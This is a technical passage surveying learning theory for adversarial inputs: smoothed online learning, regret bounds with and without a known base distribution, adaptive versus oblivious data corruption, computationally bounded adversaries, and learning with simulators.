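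Partial knowledge of μ helps a great deal. If the learner has a list of K candidates for μ, it can run one algorithm for each and combine them with Hedge, which adds about √(T ln K) to the regret over T rounds. For a million candidates and a million rounds, that is 0.4 percent of the number of rounds. This method does not work against the coin-tossing adversary because the number of possible sequences doubles with every round.

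Once T is much larger than 1/σ, a learner does not need μ. Block, Rakhlin and Shetty (2024), in *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data*, showed that plain ERM then works if the labels are *well-specified*, meaning that some function in the class gives the average label at every input. They bounded its total squared error by about √(dT)/σ. They also proved that ERM can make on the order of √(dT) mistakes on smoothed inputs even when some rule fits every label, whereas on i.i.d. inputs the number of mistakes grows only as log T.

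*Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) removed the condition on the labels. Its method uses past inputs in place of samples from μ. In the simple version, the learner divides the rounds into blocks. At the start of each block, it lists every way F can label the inputs seen so far, keeps one rule for each labelling, and runs Hedge on those rules until the block ends. Because F has VC dimension d, there are at most roughly Tᵈ such rules.

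The list works well if new inputs resemble old ones, and a smoothed adversary can break that resemblance only a limited number of times. It can send all its inputs to a new region only if that region has probability at least σ under μ, and there are at most 1/σ separate regions of that size. The simple version has regret of about (dT²/σ)^(1/3), or 22 percent of rounds in the running example. Blanchard's full algorithm, R-Cover, nests blocks within blocks and lowers this to about √(dT/σ), or 10 percent.

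An adversary can do more damage by moving only a fraction q of its inputs to each new region, since a region then needs a probability of only qσ under μ. For example, suppose σ = 0.001 and an adversary against thresholds works through 16,000 successive midpoints, staying on each for about 62 rounds. In each round it presents the current midpoint with probability 3 percent, and otherwise the input 1, whose label is always 1. This adversary is 0.001-smooth if μ gives each midpoint a probability of 0.00003 and puts the rest on the input 1. It presents about 85 percent of the midpoints at least once, and the learner can only guess a midpoint's label the first time. This forces about 6,800 mistakes in a million rounds, even though some threshold fits every label. If the learner knew μ, it would make at most 13.

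Blanchard's lower bound generalizes this by showing that, for every d, there is a class on which the adversary can force any learner that does not know μ to make at least min(√(dT(1−σ)/σ)/12, T/24) mistakes. R-Cover is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors.

Three papers from autumn 2026 extend these results. Voitovych and colleagues gave an efficient learner for arbitrary labels and an unknown μ. The learner attaches fresh Gaussian noise to the inputs it has already seen, so it needs no samples from μ, and it calls the oracle once per round. Its regret is about d√(T/σ), which is √d times the optimum.

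*Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* studies learners that predict numbers under squared loss. Blanchard had bounded their regret only against a function fixed in advance. The paper's algorithm achieves regret of about √(dT/σ) against the best function in hindsight. It runs Hedge over more than Tᵀ hypotheses, so the bound is achievable in principle, but the algorithm can't be run in practice. The paper also shows that for linear predictors in two or more dimensions, the best regret is logarithmic in T when inputs are i.i.d. (σ = 1) but grows as √T for any fixed σ below 1.

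The remaining paper, *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, considers a learner that assigns a probability to each label and loses the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. This *log loss* is infinite if the true label was given probability zero. The paper assumes well-specified labels and avoids infinite losses by keeping every predicted probability above a small minimum. Its regret bound is again about √(dT/σ) for classes described by d parameters. A lower bound shows that this is essentially the best possible for some classes, while earlier work achieved faster rates with a known μ, so not knowing μ provably increases regret under log loss too.

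The table compares the main results for predicting labels of 0 or 1, with a million rounds and d = 10. It leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Learner | Needs μ | Efficient with an oracle | Regret | Share of rounds at σ = 0.001 | At σ = 10⁻⁹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge over a cover (Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) | yes | no | √(Td ln(1/σ)) + d ln(T/σ) | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| Perturbed leader (Haghtalab and colleagues, 2022) | yes | yes | √(Td/√σ) | 1.8% | no guarantee |
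| R-Cover (Blanchard) | no | no | √(Td/σ) | 10% | no guarantee |
| Perturbed leader on past inputs (Voitovych and colleagues) | no | yes | d√(T/σ) | 32% | no guarantee |

When an attacker freely writes 20 tokens of a prompt (σ = 10⁻⁹⁴), only a learner that knows μ and has unlimited computing power has a guarantee within the first 10⁴⁸ or so rounds. A learner that knows μ but has limited computing power has a guarantee only after that, and one that does not know μ has none until at least about 10⁹⁵ rounds.

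### When there are too many labels

These classification results assume two labels. *Smoothed Online Classification can be Harder than Batch Classification* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2024) constructs a class with infinitely many labels that is learnable from a batch of i.i.d. examples but not in the smoothed online game, even at σ = 1, when all the inputs are uniform random draws.

In this class of rules, the label a rule gives to an input can identify the rule. A learner with a batch of examples can therefore reconstruct the rule from a single well-chosen example. But in the online game, the learner must predict each label before seeing it. The adversary chooses the labels after seeing the whole sequence of inputs, and smoothness doesn't restrict which labels it chooses.

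The difficulty arises only when the number of labels is enormous. Raman and colleagues show that regret can be proportional to T when there are more than 2^(T log T) labels, and that learning remains possible when the logarithm of the number of labels grows more slowly than T. A task with 50,000 labels, one for each token in a vocabulary, is well within the learnable range. Raman and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists if the adversary must choose each label before it sees later inputs.

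### Why low regret does not prevent catastrophe

Regret adds up mistakes as if the learner could recover from all of them. In the threshold game with σ = 10⁻⁹⁴, an adversary can make the learner err in each of the first 300 rounds, yet those mistakes are only 0.03 percent of a million rounds. That error rate is excellent for a spam filter, but a system that controls a chemical plant may be unable to recover from its first mistake.

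Even a small risk per mistake adds up. Suppose each mistake has a one in a thousand chance of causing irreparable harm. Regret of 0.9 percent over a million rounds allows about 8,500 mistakes, and the chance of making that many without irreparable harm is about one in 5,000. With regret of order √T, the average number of mistakes per round shrinks to zero, but the total keeps growing, and so does the chance of irreparable harm.

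In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner whose payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The learner tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. It can ask a mentor what to do in a limited number of rounds. It can also transfer what it learns between similar inputs, so copying the mentor's action on a nearby input adds little risk.

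They proved that this is impossible in general. Any algorithm either keeps asking in a fixed share of rounds or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. For example, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 10,000 equal regions, and toss a coin for each to decide which of two actions is safe there. Suppose the wrong action causes a catastrophe with probability equal to the input's distance from the nearest edge of its region, which averages 0.000025. A learner with 1,000 questions can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 regions. It has to guess in the others, so it takes the wrong action in about 45 percent of rounds. Over a million rounds the risks add up to about 11, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

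The inputs in this example can be uniform random draws, so smoothness alone does not help. The mentor's behaviour is too complicated to learn from so few questions.

Their positive theorem therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary online sense. Under this assumption, their algorithm's regret and the fraction of rounds in which it asks the mentor both approach zero as T grows. Finite Littlestone dimension is enough for any sequence of inputs, and finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are σ-smooth. Smoothness thus extends the theorem to classes such as thresholds, as it does for the regret bounds.

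The learner protects against catastrophe by asking a mentor for help. It asks at random from time to time, and also when the current input is far from every earlier input on which it saw the mentor take the action it is considering. The mentor must be able to answer before the learner acts, and the learner becomes only about as safe as the mentor. When inputs have many dimensions, almost every new input is far from all earlier ones, so the learner may have to keep asking in most rounds for a very long time.

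## How far the restriction on the adversary can be loosened

The density cap is stricter than learning requires. It excludes an adversary whose inputs carry Gaussian noise, and it applies to every event, including events that make no difference to any rule in the class. Researchers have loosened it to find the weakest restriction on the adversary that still allows learning.

### An average in place of a cap

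Let r(x) be the density of the adversary's distribution D relative to μ at the input x. A σ-smooth adversary must keep r(x) at or below 1/σ everywhere. Block and Polyanskiy instead require an *f-divergence* to be at most K. This divergence is the average of f(r(x)) over inputs drawn from μ, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. The adversary can then make some inputs far more likely than they are under μ, provided they are rare enough under μ to keep the average within K.

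The choice f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the *chi-squared divergence*. If μ is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction and the adversary moves its centre by a distance m, r has no upper limit, but the chi-squared divergence is finite and equals exp(m²) − 1. For m = 1 that is about 1.7 in any number of dimensions. But moving each of 100 coordinates by 1 makes m = 10 and the divergence about 10⁴³.

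If a finished system fails on a set B, a chi-squared budget of K limits its failure probability to μ(B) + √(Kμ(B)). With K = 1.7, an adversary can raise a failure rate of one in a million to about 0.0013. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* uses f(r) = r ln r − r + 1, which grows more slowly and so gives weaker protection. The same Gaussian shift has a KL divergence of only 0.5, but an adversary that can choose any distribution within that budget can raise a failure rate of one in a million to about 5 percent.

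If f grows no faster than a straight line, the limit is useless for learning. An example is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and μ assign to any event. An adversary limited to a total variation of 10 percent can draw from μ 90 percent of the time and play the midpoint strategy against thresholds the other 10 percent, which forces mistakes in 5 percent of rounds forever.

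Block and Polyanskiy extended the coupling to work out the effect on regret. Imitating D with an error of δ takes about K/δ draws from μ under a chi-squared budget, but about exp(K/δ) under a KL budget. The regret bound depends on the logarithm of the number of draws, plus δT for the imperfect imitation. Under a chi-squared budget, making δ tiny barely raises that logarithm, so regret stays of order √(Td) up to logarithmic factors. Under a KL budget, the best choice of δ gives regret of order (dK)^(1/3) T^(2/3). For a million rounds, d = 10 and K = 0.5, that is about 1.7 percent of the number of rounds, compared with 0.3 percent for i.i.d. inputs. Block and Polyanskiy leave open whether a better learner exists for KL. Their efficient learner does much worse under KL, since its regret per round shrinks only as 1/log T.

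### Any set of allowed distributions

Blanchard and Kpotufe drop the base distribution. They let U be any set of distributions, and the adversary picks a member of U in each round. The inputs are i.i.d. if U has one member and worst-case if U contains every distribution. They ask for which pairs of F and U a learner can make regret per round shrink to zero.

How far the restriction can be loosened depends on *disagreement regions*, the sets of inputs on which two rules in F give different labels. An adversary can cause regret only by choosing inputs on which the rules that have performed well so far disagree.

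For oblivious adversaries, the condition uses a tree like the one that defines the Littlestone dimension. Each node now holds a distribution, which may be a mixture of members of U, and each branch holds a rule from F. The tree must meet two requirements:

- The two rules just below a node disagree on a region with probability at least ε under that node's distribution.
- Any rule further down agrees with the rule on each branch leading to it, except on a region with probability at most ε/3 under the distribution at the top of that branch.

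An adversary can use such a tree by tossing a coin for each level in advance, following the branches the coins select, and labeling each input with the rule on the selected branch. With probability at least ε, the two rules disagree on the input and the learner can only guess, so its overall probability of error is at least ε/2. The rule at the end of the path errs with probability at most ε/3, so regret grows by at least ε/6 per round until the adversary reaches the end of the tree. Blanchard and Kpotufe proved that, for classes of finite VC dimension, learning is possible against oblivious adversaries exactly when, for every ε, such trees have a maximum depth.

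### What changes when the adversary can react

The condition for adaptive adversaries depends on the levels of records, which are finite lists of labelled inputs. A record has level 0 or higher if some rule in F fits it. It has level k or higher if some distribution in U gives probability at least ε to its *critical region*, the set of inputs that can be added to the record with either label to give a record of level k − 1 or higher. Roughly, the level is the number of further mistakes the adversary can set up, each with probability at least ε of occurring. Learning is possible exactly when, for every ε, the levels have a maximum. This theorem holds for every class F, in both the realizable and the agnostic setting.

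Thresholds show how the levels work. Suppose U contains only the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and the record narrows the cut-off to an interval of width w.

1. For level 1, an input must land in the interval with probability at least ε, so w must be at least ε.
2. For level 2, the input must also leave at least ε on either side of it. The critical region then has width w − 2ε, which must itself be at least ε, so w must be at least 3ε.
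3. Each further level doubles the required width and adds ε, so level k needs a width of (2ᵏ − 1)ε.

With ε = 0.001, the highest possible level is 9. A 0.001-smooth adversary can give probability 0.001 to any region that has probability 0.000001 under the uniform distribution, which raises the highest level to 19. A worst-case adversary has no highest level.

In the realizable setting, the learner predicts the label that would leave the record at the higher level, so a mistake usually lowers the level. If U contains every distribution, this rule is Littlestone's algorithm.

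The two conditions can lead to different conclusions. Suppose each input is a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1. Each rule corresponds to a list and labels that list's prefixes 1 and all other inputs 0. This class has VC dimension 1. In each round, the adversary names a list, and the environment appends one uniformly random number to produce the input.

An adaptive adversary starts from the empty list and chooses each label by tossing a coin. If the label is 1, it names the input just seen, so that the next input extends it. If the label is 0, it names the same list as before. The inputs labelled 1 are all prefixes of one growing list, so some rule fits every label, yet any learner errs in half of all rounds on average.

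An oblivious adversary has to choose all its lists before the random numbers are drawn, so the chance that any list begins with an input drawn earlier is zero. No rule can then give label 1 to more than one of the inputs, so a learner that always predicts 0 has a regret of at most 1.

The adaptive adversary in this example wins because it sees the results of the random draws and bases its later choices on them. It never looks at the learner's predictions.

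### Capping only the regions that matter

Checking every record or tree is impractical, so Blanchard and Kpotufe also give a simpler condition, *generalized smoothness*. It requires every distribution D in U to satisfy

D(B) ≤ ρ(μ(B))

for every event B in some collection, where ρ is a function that approaches 0 as its argument does. The σ-smooth adversary has ρ(x) = x/σ, and a chi-squared budget gives ρ(x) = x + √(Kx).

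If the inequality covers all events, every class of finite VC dimension is learnable, even against adaptive adversaries. Any region with probability ε under some allowed D has at least some minimum probability δ under μ. So any critical region available to the adversary is also critical for i.i.d. draws from μ, with δ in place of ε, and for those draws the levels go no higher than about d log(d/δ).

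Against oblivious adversaries, the inequality needs to hold only for sets of inputs on which two rules disagree. For a rule fixed in advance, the covering argument for smoothed adversaries depends only on the event that the rule disagrees with its proxy. But an adaptive adversary can choose inputs that favour a rule whose proxy does badly. The game with lists satisfies the weaker condition for any μ, because two rules disagree on only finitely many lists and each list has probability zero, yet an adaptive adversary still wins it.

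Linear classifiers separate the two labels with a line, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. For these classifiers, adaptivity does not affect whether learning is possible, though it may affect how fast learning happens. Blanchard and Kpotufe proved that a set U is learnable exactly when every one-dimensional projection of it is learnable for thresholds. Equivalently, some μ and ρ must satisfy the inequality for every *slab*, the space between two parallel planes.

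This condition is much weaker than a density cap. Suppose the inputs are points in a disc, and the adversary draws each one uniformly from a circle of radius 1 that it places anywhere in the disc. A circle has no area, so the adversary is not σ-smooth relative to the uniform distribution on the disc for any σ. But a strip of width 0.0001 contains at most 0.5 percent of the circle, and narrower strips contain less, so linear classifiers are learnable against this adversary.

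The result also covers polynomial classifiers and a linear classifier trained on the last layer of a fixed neural network. For the network, the slabs lie in the space of its internal features. Using the theorem there requires knowing that attackers cannot produce inputs whose features concentrate in ever thinner slabs, which is hard to check by looking at the inputs.

According to Voitovych and colleagues, a follow-up paper, *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin, 2026), shows that a technical generalization of smoothness essentially characterizes when learning is possible under such restrictions.

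### Learners that do not need to know the restriction

For linear classifiers and classes of VC dimension 1, a single algorithm succeeds against every learnable U without taking U as input. Blanchard and Kpotufe call such a learner *optimistic* because it assumes only that learning is possible.

In the version for linear classifiers in the realizable setting, the learner finds at each step the region where all the classifiers that fit the past labels predict 0, and the region where they all predict 1. It then gives the new input the label of the nearer region. For thresholds, this means placing the cut-off at the middle of the remaining interval.

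For any fixed U, an optimistic learner's regret per round shrinks to zero as the rounds go on, but the guarantee gives no rate that holds for every U. The coin-tossing adversary, which uses a different μ for each number of rounds, can still make this learner err in half of 1,000 rounds. The guarantee is therefore of little use to someone who must know how many failures to expect this year. Blanchard and Kpotufe leave open whether every class has an optimistic learner.

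### Leaving the adversary free and weakening the benchmark

Researchers have also changed other parts of the game. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2026), in *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries*, keep the inputs i.i.d. and make the adversary take its labels from a fixed class of functions. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* puts no restriction on the adversary but compares the learner with a weaker benchmark.

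The benchmark is still the best rule in F, but a rule now counts as wrong on an input if it mislabels any point within distance γ of that input. For example, a threshold rule counts as wrong whenever the input lies within γ of the cut-off, even if it labels the input correctly.

The learner can then round every input to the nearest of N fixed points, chosen so that every possible input is within γ of one. Any rule that counts as right on an input also labels its rounded point correctly. A class of VC dimension d produces at most (eN/d)ᵈ different labellings of the N points, and a learner that runs Hedge on all of them has regret of about √(Td ln(eN/d)) over T rounds. For thresholds with γ = 0.001, 500 points are enough, and over a million rounds the bound is about 0.3 percent of the rounds. The paper also proves that, for some classes, no learner can improve on this bound by more than a constant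 factor. In n dimensions, ln N grows in proportion to n, so the bound grows as √n.

This guarantee needs no assumption about attackers, but it may be weak. Against the coin-tossing adversary, the inputs soon all fall within an interval narrower than γ. A rule with its cut-off nearby then counts as wrong every time, while a rule with its cut-off elsewhere gives all the later inputs the same label and is wrong about half the time. The learner also errs half the time, so its regret against this benchmark is close to zero. An attacker who can find inputs near the boundary can therefore cause many errors without violating the bound.

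### Tampering with training data

The gap between oblivious and adaptive adversaries also appears when an adversary corrupts the data a system learns from. Suppose a learner must estimate an unknown distribution from a sample to which an adversary can add a small share of false points. An oblivious adversary chooses the distribution of the false points before the sample is drawn, while an adaptive adversary looks at the sample first.

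Earlier research had shown that any class of distributions learnable from clean samples remains learnable when an oblivious adversary adds points. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) proved that this fails for adaptive adversaries. In its counterexample, each distribution spreads some of its probability evenly over a finite set of numbers and gives a small probability to a tag that identifies the set. With clean data, the learner only has to wait for a tag.

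If the true set is very large, an adaptive adversary can look at the sample and add the tag of a much smaller set that contains every number in it. If the smaller set is the true one, the adversary adds the tag of the larger set. In both cases the learner sees the same two tags, and each fits all the numbers, so the learner cannot tell which is genuine. An oblivious adversary has to choose its false tags before seeing the sample. If the true set is very large and the adversary picks the tag of a small one, the sample soon includes numbers outside the small set, which shows that the tag is false.

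Lechner and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived, and it needs an unlimited range of possible values. For finite ranges, *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that a learner can always remove the advantage of adaptivity by collecting more data. This extends a result for adversaries that add points, from *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021). The learner collects a much larger sample than it needs and runs the original algorithm on a random part of it. The adversary can tailor its changes to the whole sample, but it cannot predict which points the algorithm will use.

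The theorem may require far more data than the original algorithm. If the original algorithm uses n points, the larger sample has on the order of n⁴(ln k)²/δ⁴ points, where k is the number of options the adversary has for each point and δ is the allowed change in the probability of any outcome. For n = 100 and δ = 0.1, that is about 5 × 10¹¹ points, even if the adversary can only keep or delete each point (k = 2).

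This is an upper bound, but some increase is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant consider estimating how many of a million possible values a uniform distribution can produce. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about 1,000 samples are enough when an oblivious adversary deletes some of the samples, but about a million are needed when the adversary is adaptive.

A guarantee against oblivious attacks may therefore fail against an attacker who watches the system and reacts, as many real attackers do. Random subsampling can help when the attacker tampers with training data, but a deployed system has to respond to each input as it arrives, so it cannot discard most of its inputs.

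## Adversaries with limited computing power

The limits so far restrict which distributions an adversary may choose, but not how much computation it takes to sample from them. A σ-smooth adversary may pick a distribution that no computer could sample from in a feasible amount of time, but real data can't come from such a distribution. The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo made this point in 1995, when he doubted that real-world inputs would be hard if producing them required solving intractable problems. An alternative is to limit only the adversary's computing power.

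Every real attacker has limited computing power, and most encryption depends on this limit, since an attacker without it could try every key. But the limit does not protect a learner of thresholds from the midpoint strategy, which takes one addition and one halving per round, so even a very weak computer can carry it out. Limiting computing power helps only if the inputs that hurt the learner are hard to produce, or if the adversary faces some further restriction.

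### Learning from samplable distributions

In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced *PAC learning* (for "probably approximately correct"), the standard definition of learning from i.i.d. data. The learner receives independent labelled examples and must produce a rule that, with probability at least 2/3, errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution. It must succeed whatever the distribution is. In 1993 Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton considered learners that need to succeed only on *samplable distributions*, those from which an efficient program can draw. They were mainly interested in the link to cryptography, and showed that if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) do not exist, then every class is learnable in this model for typical target rules.

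In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) ask how much the weaker requirement helps a learner. They measure a distribution's complexity by the size s of a circuit that generates it, where s is the number of AND, OR and NOT gates the circuit uses to turn random bits into an n-bit input. A distribution is samplable if s grows only polynomially with n.

A circuit of size s can store about s/n particular inputs, at roughly n gates each, and output one of them at random. An attacker who has found one harmful prompt can therefore send it every time and the distribution is still samplable, whereas a smooth distribution could not put all its probability on one prompt.

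### Evasive sets

Blanc and colleagues' argument depends on sets of inputs that small circuits can generate only by memorizing members. A set H of n-bit strings is *evasive* for circuits of size s if, for every distribution D that such a circuit generates, removing some k strings from H leaves a set with probability less than ε under D. The circuit may output those k strings often, but it almost never outputs any other member of H.

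A counting argument shows that large evasive sets exist. Let H include each string independently with some small probability δ. Under any one distribution D, at most k strings have probability 1/k or more. With those set aside, the probability that D lands in the rest of H depends on many independent coin tosses, each with little effect. For ε of at least 2δ, the chance that this probability reaches ε is at most e^(−εk/6). There are only about s^s circuits of size s, up to a constant factor in the exponent, so when k is a large enough multiple of (s log s)/ε, it is unlikely that any of them generates a distribution that reaches ε. Some H therefore evades them all, and it can have as many as 2^(n/2) members.

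The class of all rules that label the members of H in any way and give every other string the label 0 shatters H, so its VC dimension is the number of members of H. For n = 200, H has 2¹⁰⁰ members, or about 10³⁰, and a learner that must cope with every distribution needs at least on the order of 10³⁰ examples.

Against samplable distributions, a learner can simply memorize. It stores its m examples, repeats the stored label for any string it has seen, and predicts 0 for everything else. It can err only on a member of H that is missing from its examples:

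1. A string with probability p is missing with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−pm).
2. It therefore adds at most p·e^(−pm) to the expected error, and this is never more than 1/(em), where e is about 2.718.
3. The k strings that the circuit can reach add at most k/(em) in total, and the rest of H adds at most ε.

With k = 10,000, ε = 1 percent and a million examples, the expected error is at most 1.4 percent.

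Blanc and colleagues combine these results to obtain a class whose VC dimension is exponential in n, but which can be learned from any distribution of size s with about (s log s)/ε² examples. For n = 200, s = 10,000 and an error of 1 percent, that is roughly a billion examples, ignoring constants, instead of 10³⁰. A large VC dimension proves that some distribution is hard to learn from, but drawing examples from that distribution may be infeasible.

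### Rules that a computer can evaluate

The rules in this class are too complicated for any computer, because labelling 10³⁰ strings arbitrarily takes a circuit of nearly that size. The counting argument also gives no quick way to tell whether a string belongs to H. To get a similar result for rules that small circuits can compute, Blanc and colleagues need an *explicit* evasive set, one whose members are easy to recognize. They conjecture that such sets exist.

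This conjecture requires more than ordinary cryptography provides. In a digital signature scheme, anyone can check a signed message against a public key, but only someone with the secret key can sign a new one. The set of signed messages is therefore easy to recognize and seems hard to sample. However, it is not evasive, because a small circuit could have the secret key built in. An explicit evasive set must have no small sampler, not even one that nobody could find.

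If explicit evasive sets and one-way functions both exist, then no efficient learner can learn a certain class of efficiently computable rules for every distribution, but the memorizing learner can learn it efficiently for every samplable distribution. Inside H, these rules are *pseudorandom functions*, whose values look like coin tosses to anyone without the key, so seeing the labels of some members of H does not help an efficient learner predict the others.

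The evidence for the conjecture is indirect. Blanc and colleagues proved it for a hypothetical world in which all programs can consult one huge table of random bits. A proof without the table would also show that P ≠ NP, which is an open problem. If P equalled NP, an efficient program could sample almost uniformly from any set whose members it could recognize, and no explicit set would be evasive.

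### A slightly stronger sampler

A modest increase in the adversary's computing power can make learning far harder. For every s, Blanc and colleagues construct a class that can be learned from polynomially many examples when a circuit of size s generates the inputs, but that requires exponentially many when the circuit is larger by a factor of about n log s.

The construction takes H to be the set of values of a polynomial with about s log s coefficients of n bits each. These coefficients are a short description of H, but a circuit of size s is too small to store them. A counting argument shows that, for a suitable polynomial, such a circuit can do little better than store individual members of H. The larger circuit can store all the coefficients and compute any member from them, so it can spread its probability over all of H.

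For n = 200 and s = 10,000, the larger circuit has about 27 million gates, ignoring constants. The number of examples needed for 10 percent error rises from about 13 million to about 6 × 10²⁹.

Under the smoothness assumption, the bound on a finished system's failure rate worsens only in proportion to 1/σ, so a tester who misjudges σ by a factor of ten misjudges the bound by at most a factor of ten. Here, an attacker with 2,700 times the assumed computing power can remove the guarantee altogether, and the computing budgets of a hobbyist and a large company differ by more than that. For a real system, nobody would know in advance whether such a jump occurs, or at what budget. Blanc and colleagues leave open what would replace the VC dimension as the measure of how many examples samplable learning needs.

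### Efficient adversaries in the online game

The same ideas apply when an adversary chooses inputs one at a time. The adversary is now a circuit of size s that runs once per round and keeps memory between rounds. It receives the learner's last prediction, declares the true label and outputs the next input. Some rule in the class must always fit every label it has declared.

Blanc and colleagues give a class on which an unlimited adversary can force at least 2ⁿ/2 mistakes, while any adversary of size s can force only about s log s. For n = 200 and s = 10,000, these bounds are about 8 × 10⁵⁹ and 130,000. The learner again memorizes, predicting 1 only for strings it has already seen labeled 1.

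The proof again works by counting circuits. The learner is deterministic, so each circuit playing against it produces one fixed sequence of inputs and labels. A circuit that gives the label 1 to k different strings obeys the rules only if all k belong to H. If H contains each string independently with probability 1/2, this happens with probability 2⁻ᵏ. There are few enough circuits of size s that, for some H, none of them can give the label 1 to more than about s log s strings without breaking the rules. The learner errs at most once on each of these strings.

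This result is stronger than one about i.i.d. inputs because the adversary reacts to the learner. But the jump occurs here too. For a different class, an adversary only polynomially larger than s can count through all 2ⁿ strings and contradict the learner on every member of H, which forces at least 2ⁿ/4 mistakes.

### Learning with a simulator

These results cover classes that Blanc and colleagues designed around evasive sets. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych and colleagues obtain guarantees for every class of finite VC dimension, including thresholds, but they restrict the adversary differently, by preventing it from reacting to the learner.

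Before the game starts, a process P* generates all T inputs. The inputs may depend on one another in any way, as successive days of weather do. The labels come from a rule fixed before the process runs. The learner has a *simulator* P, a program that generates input sequences resembling those of P*, but without labels.

The guarantee depends on how closely the simulator P matches the true process P*, as measured by the KL divergence of P* from P. This is the average, over whole sequences drawn from P*, of the logarithm of the ratio of a sequence's probability under P* to its probability under P. It is zero for a perfect simulator. If the simulator picks one of a million candidate processes at random and one of them is the true process, the ratio is never more than a million, so KL is at most ln 1,000,000, or about 14.

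The best results require *conditional sampling*, in which the simulator takes the inputs seen so far and generates possible continuations, as a language model does with text. The learner's regret is then at most of the order of

√(dT(1 + KL))

This guarantee holds in the agnostic setting, and the learner is efficient if it has an oracle that finds the best rule on labelled data. With a million rounds, d = 10 and a perfect simulator, the bound is 0.3 percent of rounds, the same as for i.i.d. inputs. With a million candidate processes, it is about 1.2 percent.

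In each round, the learner simulates many sequences of future inputs and labels them at random. It then uses the oracle to compute how well the best rule could do on the past and simulated data together, once with the current label set to 1 and once with it set to 0. The learner randomizes its prediction, favouring the label that lets the best rules do better. Because an inexact simulator drifts from the true process over time, the learner divides the game into blocks and simulates only to the end of the current block.

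KL adds up over the rounds, so small errors matter. If the simulator's error contributes 0.001 per round, KL reaches 1,000 after a million rounds and the regret bound rises to 10 percent of the number of rounds. Playing longer does not reduce that percentage.

A simulator can give a useful regret bound when a density cap does not. Suppose each input is a list of n numbers, obtained by multiplying the previous list by an unknown matrix and adding Gaussian noise. No fixed base distribution gives a useful σ for large n, because 1/σ grows exponentially with n. But a simulator can draw a random matrix and run the system with it. Voitovych and colleagues show that, if the system does not grow exponentially, KL is at most of order n³, up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor, the regret bound for n = 100 and d = 10 becomes informative after about ten million rounds, whereas 1/σ would be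 at least of order 10³⁰.

### When the simulator only produces whole sequences

Some simulators can only generate complete sequences from the start. If such a simulator is perfect and the labels come from a rule in the class, T simulated sequences are enough for a regret of about d log T. The learner uses them to build a short list of representative rules and runs Hedge on the list, much as it would against a smoothed adversary.

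With an imperfect simulator, the regret includes a term of about KL·T/log(N/T), where T is the number of rounds and N is the number of simulated sequences. For a KL of 1 and a million simulated sequences per round, this term is about 5 percent of the number of rounds. Halving it requires a trillion sequences per round. Voitovych and colleagues prove that this slow improvement is unavoidable.

If the labels come from a rule outside the class, complete sequences may be useless even when the simulator is perfect. Suppose a process stores N midpoint sequences, each in its own part of the interval from 0 to 1, and plays one at random. The labels along each sequence fit some threshold, but no single threshold fits them all. A learner that has drawn N complete sequences has at least a one-in-four chance of not having seen the current one, in which case it can only guess. A conditional simulator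 solves this, because the first input identifies the sequence and the learner can use the simulator to generate the rest.

### One learner for every efficient process

The learner may not have a simulator for the process it faces. Voitovych and colleagues show that a single simulator can be used in place of every process that a program can sample within a given polynomial time limit. Roughly, the simulator picks a program at random, favouring short ones, and runs it for the permitted time.

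If the shortest suitable program for the true process is K bits long, the simulator picks it with probability about 1/(K²·2ᴷ). Every event is therefore at most about K²·2ᴷ times as likely under the true process as under the simulator. This makes the sequence of inputs σ-smooth with the simulator as its base distribution and σ about 1/(K²·2ᴷ). The smoothness holds for the entire sequence, not for each round, so the inputs can still depend strongly on one another.

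A learner that uses this simulator has a regret of about

d log T + d·K²·2ᴷ

The same learner works for every process within the time limit and needs no information about which one is used. Its regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows.

In practice the bound is very weak. For thresholds (d = 1), it is about 420 million mistakes with a 20-bit program and about 10³⁴ with a 100-bit program, which is as long as about 12 characters of ASCII text. The learner's running time also grows as Tᵈ, which is 10⁶⁰ for a million rounds and d = 10. Another version of the learner has a regret of only about d log T + dK, but its running time is exponential in T.

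The factor 2ᴷ explains why the result does not contradict the impossibility of learning thresholds. A process can steer its midpoints towards an unpredictable cut-off only if its program stores a new random bit for every round. The program is then about T bits long, so the bound far exceeds the number of rounds. If the process tosses fresh coins instead, it cannot follow a cut-off that is already fixed. Its midpoints soon all fall on one side of the true cut-off, after which every label is predictable, so a learner makes at most two mistakes on average.

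The universal simulator can only generate complete sequences, so the labels must come from a fixed rule in the class. Conditional sampling, which continues an observed sequence, would remove this restriction and the factor Tᵈ. But it would require working out which programs probably produced the sequence, and Voitovych and colleagues explain that standard cryptographic assumptions rule out doing this efficiently.

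### What the input process may not do

In all these results, the inputs do not depend on the learner's predictions, although with a conditional simulator the labels may depend on earlier predictions. Someone who rewrites a prompt in response to a refusal violates the condition on inputs, as does any automated attack that learns from its failures.

The labels also must not depend on future inputs. Without this condition, the coin-tossing adversary against thresholds would be allowed. It needs so little computation that limiting its computing power does not prevent the attack. The learner can simulate it perfectly, and each label records only whether the next midpoint lies to the left or the right. The learner would still err in half of all rounds.

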